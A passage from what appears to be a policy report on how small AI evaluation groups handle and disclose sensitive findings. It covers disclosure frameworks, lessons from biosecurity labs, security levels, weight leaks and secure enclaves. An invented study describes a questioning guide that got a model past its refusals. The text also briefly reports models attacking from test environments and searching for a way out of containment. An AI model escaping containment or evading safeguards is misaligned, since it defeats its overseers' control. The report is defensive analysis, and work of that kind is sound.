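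This arrangement preserves some outside scrutiny of the withheld part, but readers have to trust that the third party is competent and reviewed it carefully. It also gives another organization a copy to protect. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a thorough report of a badly designed test could get full marks.

Developers still need to make their model reports more complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Each contained useful details that the others left out.

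The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues more broadly for openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. The institute says evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, and should at least explain a test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. It says they should practice "selective disclosure", withholding particular details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test.

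The institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. If the test questions are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked them, and perhaps provide harmless artificial examples. The institute also recommends keeping a large share of questions private, because a developer could use published ones to generate similar training material.

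AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency. The Canadian post is one of several by members of an international network of government institutes, and it doesn't bind evaluators.

AI companies, by contrast, restrict sharing by default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. Its public tier includes the main findings, a general description of the methods, and the study's limitations. Detailed methods and fully specified threats go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model go only to those who need them to make decisions. The evaluator can share a weakness more widely after the developer fixes it, or after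 a set time such as 12 months.

The two approaches lead to the same decision in most clear cases. They differ when nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, since the Canadian default is to publish it and the Forum's is to withhold it. For a small evaluator, the Canadian default seems better for results and descriptions of tests, where the main danger is that nobody can check the work. The Forum's caution makes more sense for methods, because the evaluator can release them later.

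Many of the Forum's experts wanted to publish the techniques that draw out a model's abilities, but too few agreed for the techniques to go in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on a technique, or a general principle such as giving the model tools.

Some experts also told the Forum that claiming a model can't do something dangerous calls for more openness. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, and the result reveals no working attack. A method that failed on one model might still succeed on a stronger one, so a negative result isn't a reason to publish everything.

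### From result to decision: an invented example

An evaluator with eight staff tests whether a model already sold to the public helps novices with laboratory biology. It recruits 60 people with no laboratory training and randomly assigns them to two groups of 30. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a known biological weapon.

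Eighteen of the 30 people with the model succeeded, compared with six of the 30 without it. The difference was 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 63. The participants with the model also had a two-page guide to questioning it that staff had spent three weeks developing. In a pilot without the guide, the model often refused to help.

The group had decided before the study who would do what. The project leader writes the report but doesn't decide what to publish, because a striking result would be good for the leader's career. The director makes that decision, and a colleague from another project is assigned to argue for openness. An outside microbiologist with biosecurity experience reviews everything, including the guide. A statistician reviews only the scores and the study design, and doesn't need the guide. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the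 Frontier Model Forum likewise releases its own biology publications only after careful review by experts in the field.

The group notifies the developer first, sending its security team the scores, the guide and three transcripts over an encrypted channel on the day the director confirms the result. The next day, the group sends the scores and the guide to a government AI institute and asks whether other evaluators have reported anything similar. Because the model is already on sale, the group used an ordinary customer account and has no contract that gives the developer a right to approve the report. If the model were unreleased, the group would have needed to settle these steps in the access agreement.

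The director gives the developer 30 business days to strengthen its safeguards, normally the longest delay the European code of practice allows. After five weeks the developer installs a new filter. The group tries the guide again, and the model refuses. The director then decides what to publish.

| Layer | Developer | Government institute | Two trusted evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
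| The model helped novices | Day 1 | Day 2 | After the fix | After the fix |
| Success rates and uncertainty | Day 1 | Day 2 | After the fix | After the fix |
| The guide | Day 1 | Day 2 | After the fix, for replication | Withheld |
| Transcripts | Three examples | On request | No | Withheld |

The public report names the model and describes the participants, how the group assigned them, how much time they had and which safeguards were active. It calls the task a harmless stand-in for one step of a biological threat, but doesn't identify the step. It acknowledges that success on the stand-in may not carry over to the real step, and that 60 people is a small sample. It also says that staff spent three weeks developing a guide, so readers know that a novice with only the model might have done worse.

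As STREAM recommends for sensitive details, the report includes a short statement from the government institute that it has read the guide and considers the report's description of it fair. The group also says that the missing guide is important to its conclusions, because nobody can reproduce the 60% success rate without it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends saying whether missing material is important to the conclusions when a developer redacts an evaluator's report.

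If the developer had done nothing for 30 business days, the decision would have been harder. The Frontier Model Forum advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks, but following that advice indefinitely would protect the least responsive company. The director could publish the result without naming the model and press the government institute to act. Readers might still guess the model, since few models would be capable enough.

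The group also keeps a record of what it withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers list what they withhold, justify the decision, explain any protective measures and how others could get access, and state when they will reconsider. The group lists the guide and the transcripts, which it withheld because the guide might work on other models. Qualified evaluators can apply to the director for access, and the director will reconsider the decision after six months, or sooner if someone else publishes a similar method.

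The record also includes the reviewers' advice, any disagreements, the date of the decision and the names of everyone who received the guide. The group encrypts the record and stores it separately from the public report's files. It could also publish the record's hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. If the group releases the record later, readers can use the hash to check that nobody has rewritten it.

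When the six months are up, the director has someone try the guide on the latest models. If it no longer works on any of them, the group can consider publishing it so that other researchers can check the whole study.

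## What small biosecurity laboratories do and what carries over

Biologists were deciding what to secure and what to publish long before AI evaluators existed, and in the United States the law decides some of this for them. A laboratory needs a federal certificate to store plague bacteria, and inspectors can arrive unannounced, while an AI evaluator needs only the developer's agreement to keep transcripts from an unreleased model.

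### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety means preventing accidents with dangerous organisms, such as a researcher pricking a finger on a contaminated needle. Biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse, such as a colleague stealing a vial. A July 2026 policy defines biosecurity to include protecting "critical relevant biological materials and information" (United States Government, 2026), so stealing a notebook could also be a biosecurity breach.

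A locked door helps with both safety and security, but the two can conflict. A sign that names the virus behind a door helps firefighters avoid infection and could also lead a thief to it.

Evaluators have similar problems. The attacks that models carried out from AISI's and Irregular's test environments were closer to biosafety failures, while the theft of METR's key was a biosecurity failure. The comparison with biosafety is loose, though, because OpenAI's models, unlike a virus, searched for a way out of their containment.

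### What a registered laboratory must do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) lists organisms and poisons that could severely threaten public health, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these regulations and similar ones for animal and plant diseases.

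A 12-person laboratory that wants to study the plague bacterium must first register. The certificate covers one location, named organisms and specified activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must get approval before adding a room or a new line of work.

The laboratory must also name a Responsible Official, who has the authority to enforce the rules and must be physically present on site. An alternate can stand in. If the official leaves, the laboratory can keep holding or using the bacteria only if it appoints another approved person.

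Everyone who could get hold of the bacteria needs government approval, even someone who has a freezer key and never uses it. The FBI checks each person's records, and the approval expires after three years at most. Plague is in Tier 1, the highest-risk group, so the laboratory must also do its own assessment of whether staff are suitable, before they start and for as long as they have access. Staff are expected to report their own problems and each other's.

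The written security plan has to fit the site. Approved staff may not share passwords or keycards, and they must escort cleaners and repair workers who might otherwise reach the bacteria. They have to tell the Responsible Official immediately if they lose a key, or a computer holding information that could help someone gain access. For Tier 1 organisms, the laboratory needs at least three physical barriers. Police or guards must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do.

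The plan must also cover information systems. The laboratory has to apply least privilege, keep its software patched, defend against malicious code and have a backup in case its electronic locks or cameras fail.

The laboratory records who enters, with the date and time, and keeps the records for three years. At least once a year, it must hold drills to test its security, biosafety and incident response plans, and write down who took part, what went wrong and what it fixed. If it discovers a theft or loss, it must immediately notify the program and the appropriate law enforcement agencies, even if it later finds the material. It must submit a full form within seven days.

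The rules on information mostly protect details that would help someone steal pathogens or toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017) lists passwords, inventory logs, rosters of approved staff and the security plans themselves, but not research results. Its technical standard is also modest and dated, with references to BlackBerrys. Under the guidance, ordinary antivirus software is sufficient for most laboratories, and staff may log in with network passwords, which TA419's fake Microsoft page was designed to steal. An evaluator with METR's login system already goes well beyond this standard.

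### What the program counted in 2024

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved people, according to its latest annual report. During the year, inspectors made 196 visits and the program barred 18 people, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of serious criminal convictions.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory found its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to poor record keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. The program passed 14 security matters to the FBI, including a trespasser who never reached the laboratory and one suspected phishing email.

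Accidents were far more common. There were 273 reports of releases, a category that includes spills, needle injuries and exposures at an open bench. Laboratories provided medical checks or treatment to 945 people, and nobody became ill. Most of the reports (190) came from organizations that weren't registered. These were typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories that had handled a patient's sample before anyone knew what was in it.

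Such a laboratory must secure the organism, report it, and then transfer or destroy it. Small AI groups could use a similar default for sensitive material they didn't request. If a stranger emailed a policy group an AI company's internal test results, one person would move the file somewhere safe, stop others from forwarding it, and decide what to keep. But the group shouldn't automatically notify the company, because that could expose a whistleblower.

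### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute about withholding biological research began in 2011. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other's to *Nature*.

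In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions of both papers without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the full versions through a restricted channel.

That channel didn't exist, and nobody managed to build it in time. Someone would have had to decide which flu researchers and health agencies around the world qualified, then trust all of them not to pass on a short list of mutations. Specialists who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that this wasn't practical and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

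US law made redaction harder. Basic research is largely exempt from export controls if the researchers intend to publish it, so withholding the details could have brought the work under those controls. Copies in government files might also have been obtainable through freedom-of-information requests. The redaction also came late, since Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and colleagues and reviewers had already read the manuscripts.

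In March 2012, after considering revised papers and new information, the board changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the meeting had been set up to favor publication. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer, Fouchier's only after the Dutch government granted an export license.

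An evaluator can avoid some of this trouble by deciding who will receive a sensitive method before it has one, and by leaving the details out of its first draft and first conference talk. The problem with the mutations is harder to avoid, because they were short enough to memorize and were also much of the scientific finding. A single sentence that makes any model drop its safeguards would be just as hard to redact. By contrast, the evaluator in the invented example of the biology study could withhold a two-page guide and still publish a result that made sense.

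### Reviewing research that could be misused

The US government issued its first general policy on reviewing such research in the same week that the board changed its mind, and later revised it several times. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous and called for a stricter policy.

The replacement came out on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and is likely to have one of seven results, such as making an organism more transmissible or helping it evade a vaccine. The harm to society can include an information hazard. Research that only *might* have one of the seven results can get funding after a review.

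The lead scientist first states in writing whether the project could qualify. If it could, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five qualified people weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. An independent federal board then advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. If a funded project later appears to qualify, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. The federal board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

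The policy was not yet fully in force in early December 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension from May 2025 remains in place until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists.

Most AI evaluations fall outside the policy. Purely computational work is allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. However, a plan to make a computer-designed organism would need review. The policy leaves the H5N1 problem largely to the journals, which it says "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts.

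Some of this process could work for AI. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology for practices that AI companies could borrow. They recommend a standard questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publication, a review board with members from safety and security teams, and private, time-stamped storage for findings that a company holds back. A time stamp could prove who made a discovery first, which might make researchers more willing to wait to publish.

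An evaluator with eight staff can fill in a questionnaire, but it can't find five qualified reviewers among them who have no stake in the project. Several evaluators could share a review board, but its members would then see findings from competing developers' models, so each access agreement would have to allow that sharing.

### How biosecurity nonprofits protect their information

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, which people usually learn to solve through hands-on work. In SecureBio's 2025 paper on the test, expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. SecureBio published the method and results but kept the question set private and shares it selectively. This protects the questions from the public but not from the companies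 whose models are tested, and several developers have reported scores.

Companies that make DNA to order screen each request against sequences from known hazards, so they need to use the hazard database constantly. If the database included little-known dangers, anyone who read it would learn about them.

SecureDNA, a Swiss nonprofit, uses cryptography so that DNA companies can check orders for hazards without reading its database. The company's software cuts an order into short pieces and converts each piece *x* into a number, *H*(*x*). It disguises the number by raising it to a random power *r* and sends the result to several key servers. Together, the servers raise that result to a secret power *k*, which no single server holds. The company's software then removes *r*, leaving *H*(*x*)^*k*, and looks for a match in a database that stores every hazard in the same scrambled form.

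The order stays hidden from the key servers, and a thief who copied the database would get a list of meaningless numbers. To test a guess, the thief would have to query the key servers, which can limit the number of queries. The main remaining weakness is that anyone allowed to screen sequences can learn something from which ones match.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, in Geneva, takes the opposite approach with its free screening software, the Common Mechanism. Anyone can download the software and its reference databases, which come from public sources, so outsiders can find mistakes in them. Publishing a database makes sense for hazards that are already on government lists, while hiding it is more useful for dangers that aren't widely known.

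Evaluators could borrow SecureDNA's method to let a developer search its training data for leaked test questions without seeing the questions. The search would work best for exact copies and would probably miss paraphrased questions.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Registered laboratory | Small AI safety group | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Federal certificate for one site and named organisms | None; the developer decides whom to admit | No |
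| Vetting | FBI records check, repeated every three years | References and whatever checks employment law allows | Partly |
| Responsible person | Approved official, on site, with an alternate | One named person and a deputy | Yes |
| Access rules | Role-based access and a log of every entry | Least privilege and a log of every query | Yes |
| Drills | At least once a year, with written results | The same | Yes |
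| Reporting | Immediate notice to the program and police | Immediate notice to the developer and anyone harmed | Yes, without a central agency |
| Proof that material is harmless | Tests that no live organism survives | An attempt to recover what someone redacted | Yes |
| Inventory | Count of vials or weight of toxin | List of keys, devices and copies | Only for things that can go missing |

Naming a responsible person takes almost no effort. The useful part of the federal rule is that the work can't continue without one. A group that is still recruiting a head of security, as METR was in September, can name an interim person and a substitute for when that person is on vacation.

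A drill for a stolen API key could take half an hour. Someone announces that a key has leaked, and the group records how long it takes until the provider rejects it. On the first attempt, the group may well discover that only one person has the password for the provider's website.

The reporting rule worth copying is that a loss must be reported even if the material is recovered. A group that finds its lost laptop in a taxi office a day later will be tempted to say nothing, but somebody may have copied the files in the meantime.

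Vetting carries over less well because an evaluator can't order this kind of FBI check. The check also finds only what is on record. In 2024 the program barred one person for every 234 approvals, mostly for reasons unrelated to any sign of planned misuse. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with a respectable career, the kind of person the ongoing suitability checks for Tier 1 staff are aimed at.

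A physical inventory can't detect data theft, because a thief can copy a transcript and leave the original in place. Inventories of microbes can also miss a theft. The regulation requires laboratories to weigh their toxins but only to count the vials or tubes that hold organisms, so a thief could take a tiny sample from a vial and grow more without changing the count. For both microbes and data, a log of who had access is better evidence than a count of what remains. An evaluator should still keep an inventory of its hardware keys, laptops and active API keys, since those can be lost or forgotten.

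The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* also describes physical barriers as a way to delay an intruder until responders arrive. Fifteen minutes is a quick police response, but a thief could download all of a small evaluator's transcripts in less time. Download limits are the nearest equivalent to a physical barrier. The approach carries over better to a stolen API key, because the thief has to keep using the key and the evaluator can cancel it.

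Laboratories that kill a dangerous organism before shipping it must first show that their method works by testing for survivors. In 2015, the Army learned that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for years in samples that were supposed to be dead. An evaluator that publishes redacted transcripts runs the same kind of risk. Before release, a colleague should try to recover the hidden text by copying it from under the black boxes or piecing it together from the rest of the report.

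The largest difference is that the United States licenses these laboratories, while no government appears to license AI evaluators. No 2026 law seems to have changed that, and California's SB 53, the European code of practice and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard don't create a license either. So nobody outside an evaluator's contracts with its clients inspects its security or collects reports of its mistakes. An evaluator with four clients may have to follow four sets of rules, while one with no contract, such as a group that tests public models through an ordinary account, may have no rules to follow.

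### Is biology a good model?

The rules are a burden even for laboratories with plenty of support. In 2024 the program approved 960 changes to registrations, about four per laboratory, and a new application that had been pending since 2019. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organizations gave up their registrations. The three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the material, though a laboratory that had decided the paperwork wasn't worth it could give the same answer.

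The registered laboratories are also larger than "small laboratory" suggests. On average, each had about 40 people approved for access, which is more than METR employs. Only 5% of the organizations were private nonprofits. The official guidance assumes that most have an IT department to consult. The program therefore offers little evidence about how an eight-person organization would cope.

Stricter review may also stop useful work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the broad categories in the July 2026 policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The policy replaces a list of organisms with a judgment about risk. A list misses new dangers, but scientists can check it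 quickly. Scientists who fail to recognize a dangerous project could now lose federal funding for up to five years, so cautious ones may avoid any project that might be judged dangerous.

Compliance has been uneven. The Dugway shipments came from a military laboratory inside the system, but dangerous organisms have also been found outside it. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a summary of a government notice, mentions at least 100 discoveries of listed organisms or toxins in unregistered facilities since 2003. These can be old samples that nobody remembered. Evaluators will make similar discoveries in a few years, such as finding transcripts in a former colleague's cloud folder that a model's developer had asked to have deleted.

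The hardest claim to support is that the rules prevent misuse. The program points out that work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness among the general public since 2003. That is reassuring about accidents, but deliberate misuse was already rare before the rules existed. A year without thefts also proves little, because one could happen by chance. If each of the 230 laboratories had a 1.3% chance of a theft every year, they would average about three thefts a year and still have a 5% chance of a year with none. Unnoticed thefts wouldn't appear in the figures.

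The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and argues that the US system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat because its tools haven't kept up with technology. Inspecting freezers, for example, won't catch someone who orders DNA and builds a virus elsewhere.

Running drills and putting someone in charge still make sense for evaluators, since both are cheap and would also help with ordinary mistakes. The case for copying the whole system, with its certificates and federal background checks, is much weaker. Most of all, AI evaluators lack an annual count of losses and accidents like the program's. METR has published its incidents voluntarily, but without similar reports from other groups, nobody can tell whether METR is unusually careless, unusually honest or about average.

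## How much security is enough for a small organization

Federal rules for biological laboratories get stricter as the organisms get more dangerous. No regulator sets a similar scale for AI evaluators, so small groups must set their own. Proportionate security means matching protection to what an organization holds and who would try to get it. A policy group whose only secret is an embargoed draft can reasonably stop at strong logins and one restricted folder. If it learns the name of a source at an AI company, it has to protect that name much more carefully, but its payroll needs no more protection than before.

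A rough calculation can show whether a control is worth buying. Suppose one costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $600,000 theft from 10% to 5%. It prevents an average of $30,000 in losses a year, which is more than it costs, so the group should buy it. But the calculation has to include other people's losses. METR's own accounts would have shown almost no loss from the March theft, because the stolen credits had been free. If someone steals a key to a reduced-safeguard model, nearly all the harm may fall on people outside the organization.

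### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research organization, sets out the best-known scale, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Weights are a trained model's parameters. Each level describes a system that would probably stop a certain class of attacker. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), restates the resources each class can put into a single operation.

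| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and a state's help |
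| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, and a state's help |

SL1 consists of basics such as updated software and multifactor login. An organization at SL2 applies good practice everywhere, requires hardware keys for sensitive actions and has outsiders test its defenses. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds protections against them, such as letting staff reach model weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

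The higher levels also need more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. METR's four layers, from login to proxy, probably wouldn't count as four on this scale, because they aren't fully independent.

In 2024, RAND thought no one could yet achieve SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

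The scale fits small evaluators poorly because they seldom hold weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a defender can watch for the large transfer needed to steal them, but a release date fits in one sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore adapted the levels to "algorithmic insights", the know-how that improves AI systems, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. These insights are closer to METR's most sensitive category, which includes architectures and training processes, but the adapted levels still leave out confidential sources and transcripts about pathogens.

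The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. The thief who took METR's key in March needed little more than weaknesses like these. Their report also lists coworking spaces among places with weaker physical security, and METR works in one.

The first two levels for insights add little burden. The fourth requires shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a ban on cloud-based AI coding assistants, and the ban would be inconvenient for an organization that studies AI agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights deserve which level. A sensible target for most small groups would be SL2 throughout, plus SL3's restrictions on insiders for the few most sensitive files.

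### What a SOC 2 report shows

A developer can check some of an evaluator's controls by asking for a SOC 2 report. In the report, an independent accounting firm compares the controls with published criteria for security and, if the evaluator chooses, other subjects such as confidentiality.

For a Type I report, which covers design on one date, the auditor might confirm that the organization has a process for closing the accounts of people who leave. For a Type II report, which usually covers several months of operation, the auditor might pick ten people who left and check when the organization closed their accounts. If three accounts stayed open, the report should list the lapse.

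Neither type corresponds to a RAND level or shows that a determined attacker would fail. The organization also helps decide which systems the audit covers, so a developer should read the scope before the conclusion.

METR had a Type I report before both of its 2026 incidents. In the March incident, a researcher had put a key on a personal server, and in the May incident, some sensitive transcripts were in a database where they didn't belong. Both were failures to follow a design. A Type I audit doesn't test whether people follow the design, so the incidents don't mean the auditor made a mistake. A Type II audit might have caught the misfiled transcripts if the auditor had happened to sample that database. It would probably have missed the server, because auditors choose their samples from systems the organization knows about.

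A Type I report is therefore decent evidence that an organization has thought about security and written it down, but weak evidence of the security a thief would actually face. A new evaluator can get a Type I report as soon as its controls exist, but it has to run them for months before it can get a Type II report.

### Should small groups hold what states want?

Some of the material evaluators hold is valuable enough that states might try to steal it, and small organizations can't keep states out. Some people therefore argue that small organizations shouldn't hold such material.

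The claim about states' interest is well supported for weights and training secrets, since foreign spies already target the companies that have them. It is weaker for most transcripts and scores. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 is meant to stop. States still have to choose their targets, and they would weigh an evaluator against defense ministries and chipmakers. They might well target an evaluator that holds the secrets of four leading developers, but almost certainly not a group that studies only open models.

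A small organization can't stop a state's most expensive operations, but it can stop the attack a state is most likely to use against it. RAND points out that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. But states also run cheap operations, such as TA419's fake login page, which hardware keys costing tens of dollars each would have defeated.

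Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if somebody else can keep the material more safely without too much loss of oversight. The company can do this for weights. It has to keep a copy anyway, and the evaluator's would be an extra one. If a thief has a 5% chance each year of getting the company's copy and, independently, a 10% chance of getting the evaluator's, the second copy raises the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 14.5%.

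That reasoning is convincing for closed weights and for old files of several companies' secrets, but much less so for sources and evidence. Giving a confidential source's name to the company for safekeeping would defeat the purpose of keeping it confidential, and an evaluator needs to keep the evidence for an unwelcome finding somewhere the company can't delete it. Staff who have learned a training secret also can't hand it back.

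### The LLaMA leak

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model shows the risk of relying on recipients to protect model weights. Meta planned to release the model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on 4chan a week after the announcement, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford. Even if Meta revoked a recipient's permission, it could not retrieve the copies.

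Some people suspected that the leak was deliberate. Not everyone regretted it, because the leak prompted a lot of work on open models. People would feel differently about the leak of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Mistral had apparently shared it with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral shared the model for product development, not for an audit. But an evaluator that receives weights creates the same risk as a business partner does.

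A company could respond by letting outsiders only send prompts. Volkov and colleagues think that would make weight leaks unlikely but audits too shallow. Interpretability researchers would be the most limited, since they can do almost nothing without gradients.

### Ways to do the work without keeping the secrets

An evaluator can simply keep less, or it can study the model where someone else protects it.

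| Approach | What interpretability researchers can do | Main cost | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold less | Anything on open models; on closed ones, whatever they finish before deleting the data | Less evidence for later questions | Small, because the group needs nobody's permission |
| Work on the company's premises | Potentially everything, including activations and gradients | Travel and slower work | The company controls the room and often the computers |
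| Use a restricted interface | The operations that the developer has built in | Engineering by the developer; limits on output | The company can record every request and refuse some |
| Use a secure enclave | Run code that both sides have approved | Specialist engineering and time for approvals | The company can't read the tests, but it has to approve the code |

Keeping less data is the cheapest option, but an organization that deletes records can destroy evidence it later needs. Anthropic couldn't have found the intrusions from Irregular's test environment if it had deleted the records of its old runs. An evaluator could instead move old transcripts to an encrypted offline archive that requires two people to open.

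For on-site work, Volkov and colleagues recommended secure rooms like those that intelligence agencies use, where visitors surrender their phones, work with full access and can't carry data out. They believed that shared rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies could easily be worth the money, but they left the cost analysis for later. They also didn't know whether such a room would slow an auditor down by 20% or by a factor of ten.

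*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests a narrower version, in which only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Fewer people could then leak it, but the rest of the team would have to trust those members' account. A university room would give the evaluator more independence than a company's office, but the company would have to either connect the room to its servers or send the weights there, and sending them would create another copy that could be stolen.

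A restricted interface lets researchers examine a model remotely without downloading its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that it can support some of the techniques that normally require full access. How well it protects the weights depends heavily on how much data it releases. If the weights take up two terabytes and the interface releases at most 10 gigabytes a day, someone who found a way to extract them through it would need at least 200 days.

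The same limit could cripple interpretability research. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), its activations come to two megabytes per token. A 1,000-token transcript would produce two gigabytes, so a researcher could download the activations for only five a day. Running the analysis on the developer's servers and downloading only the results would be better, but the developer could then see what the researcher is looking for. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

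### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that computes on data its operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can use one with PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

The developer prepares its model, and the evaluator prepares its questions and test code. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a cloud service, and pays for it. Both then request a signed hash of the software the enclave is running and check that it matches what they agreed on. They upload their material, review the code and approve it. The enclave then runs the test and releases the agreed results. Whoever started the enclave can turn it off but has no other special power over it.

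In a 2024 pilot, staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI tried the procedure using harmless stand-ins: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The hardware slows computation by less than 5%.

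Human approval was therefore the slowest step. The delay matters a great deal in interpretability, where researchers use each result to decide what to try next, but hardly matters for a fixed set of questions that both sides approve once. At 27 minutes per approval, approving ten experiments would take about four and a half hours of everyone's day. The two sides could approve a set of permitted operations in advance, but someone would have to make sure that no combination of them revealed the weights.

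Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 with a test in which the evaluators couldn't see a Gemini model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

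Because both sides had real secrets to protect, this pilot is much better evidence than the 2024 one. But Flash-Lite is a small, older model, and the evaluators tested it with prompts, so it doesn't show that researchers could study a leading model's activations this way. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the hardware worked as intended and kept Google from reading the prompts.

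Enclaves have had flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites several kinds of attack on them, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. It also notes that, as of 2025, the secure mode of the graphics chips that run AI models did not extend across several chips, which would be a problem for the largest models. Trask and colleagues warn that a cluster of enclaves could leak information through the timing of messages between its chips, and they had not yet found a way to hide the model's architecture from the researcher.

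For now, enclaves seem best for confidential questions on models small enough to fit inside them. A restricted interface or on-site work at the company is more practical for interpretability research on the largest closed models, though both give the company more control.

### When security requirements shut evaluators out

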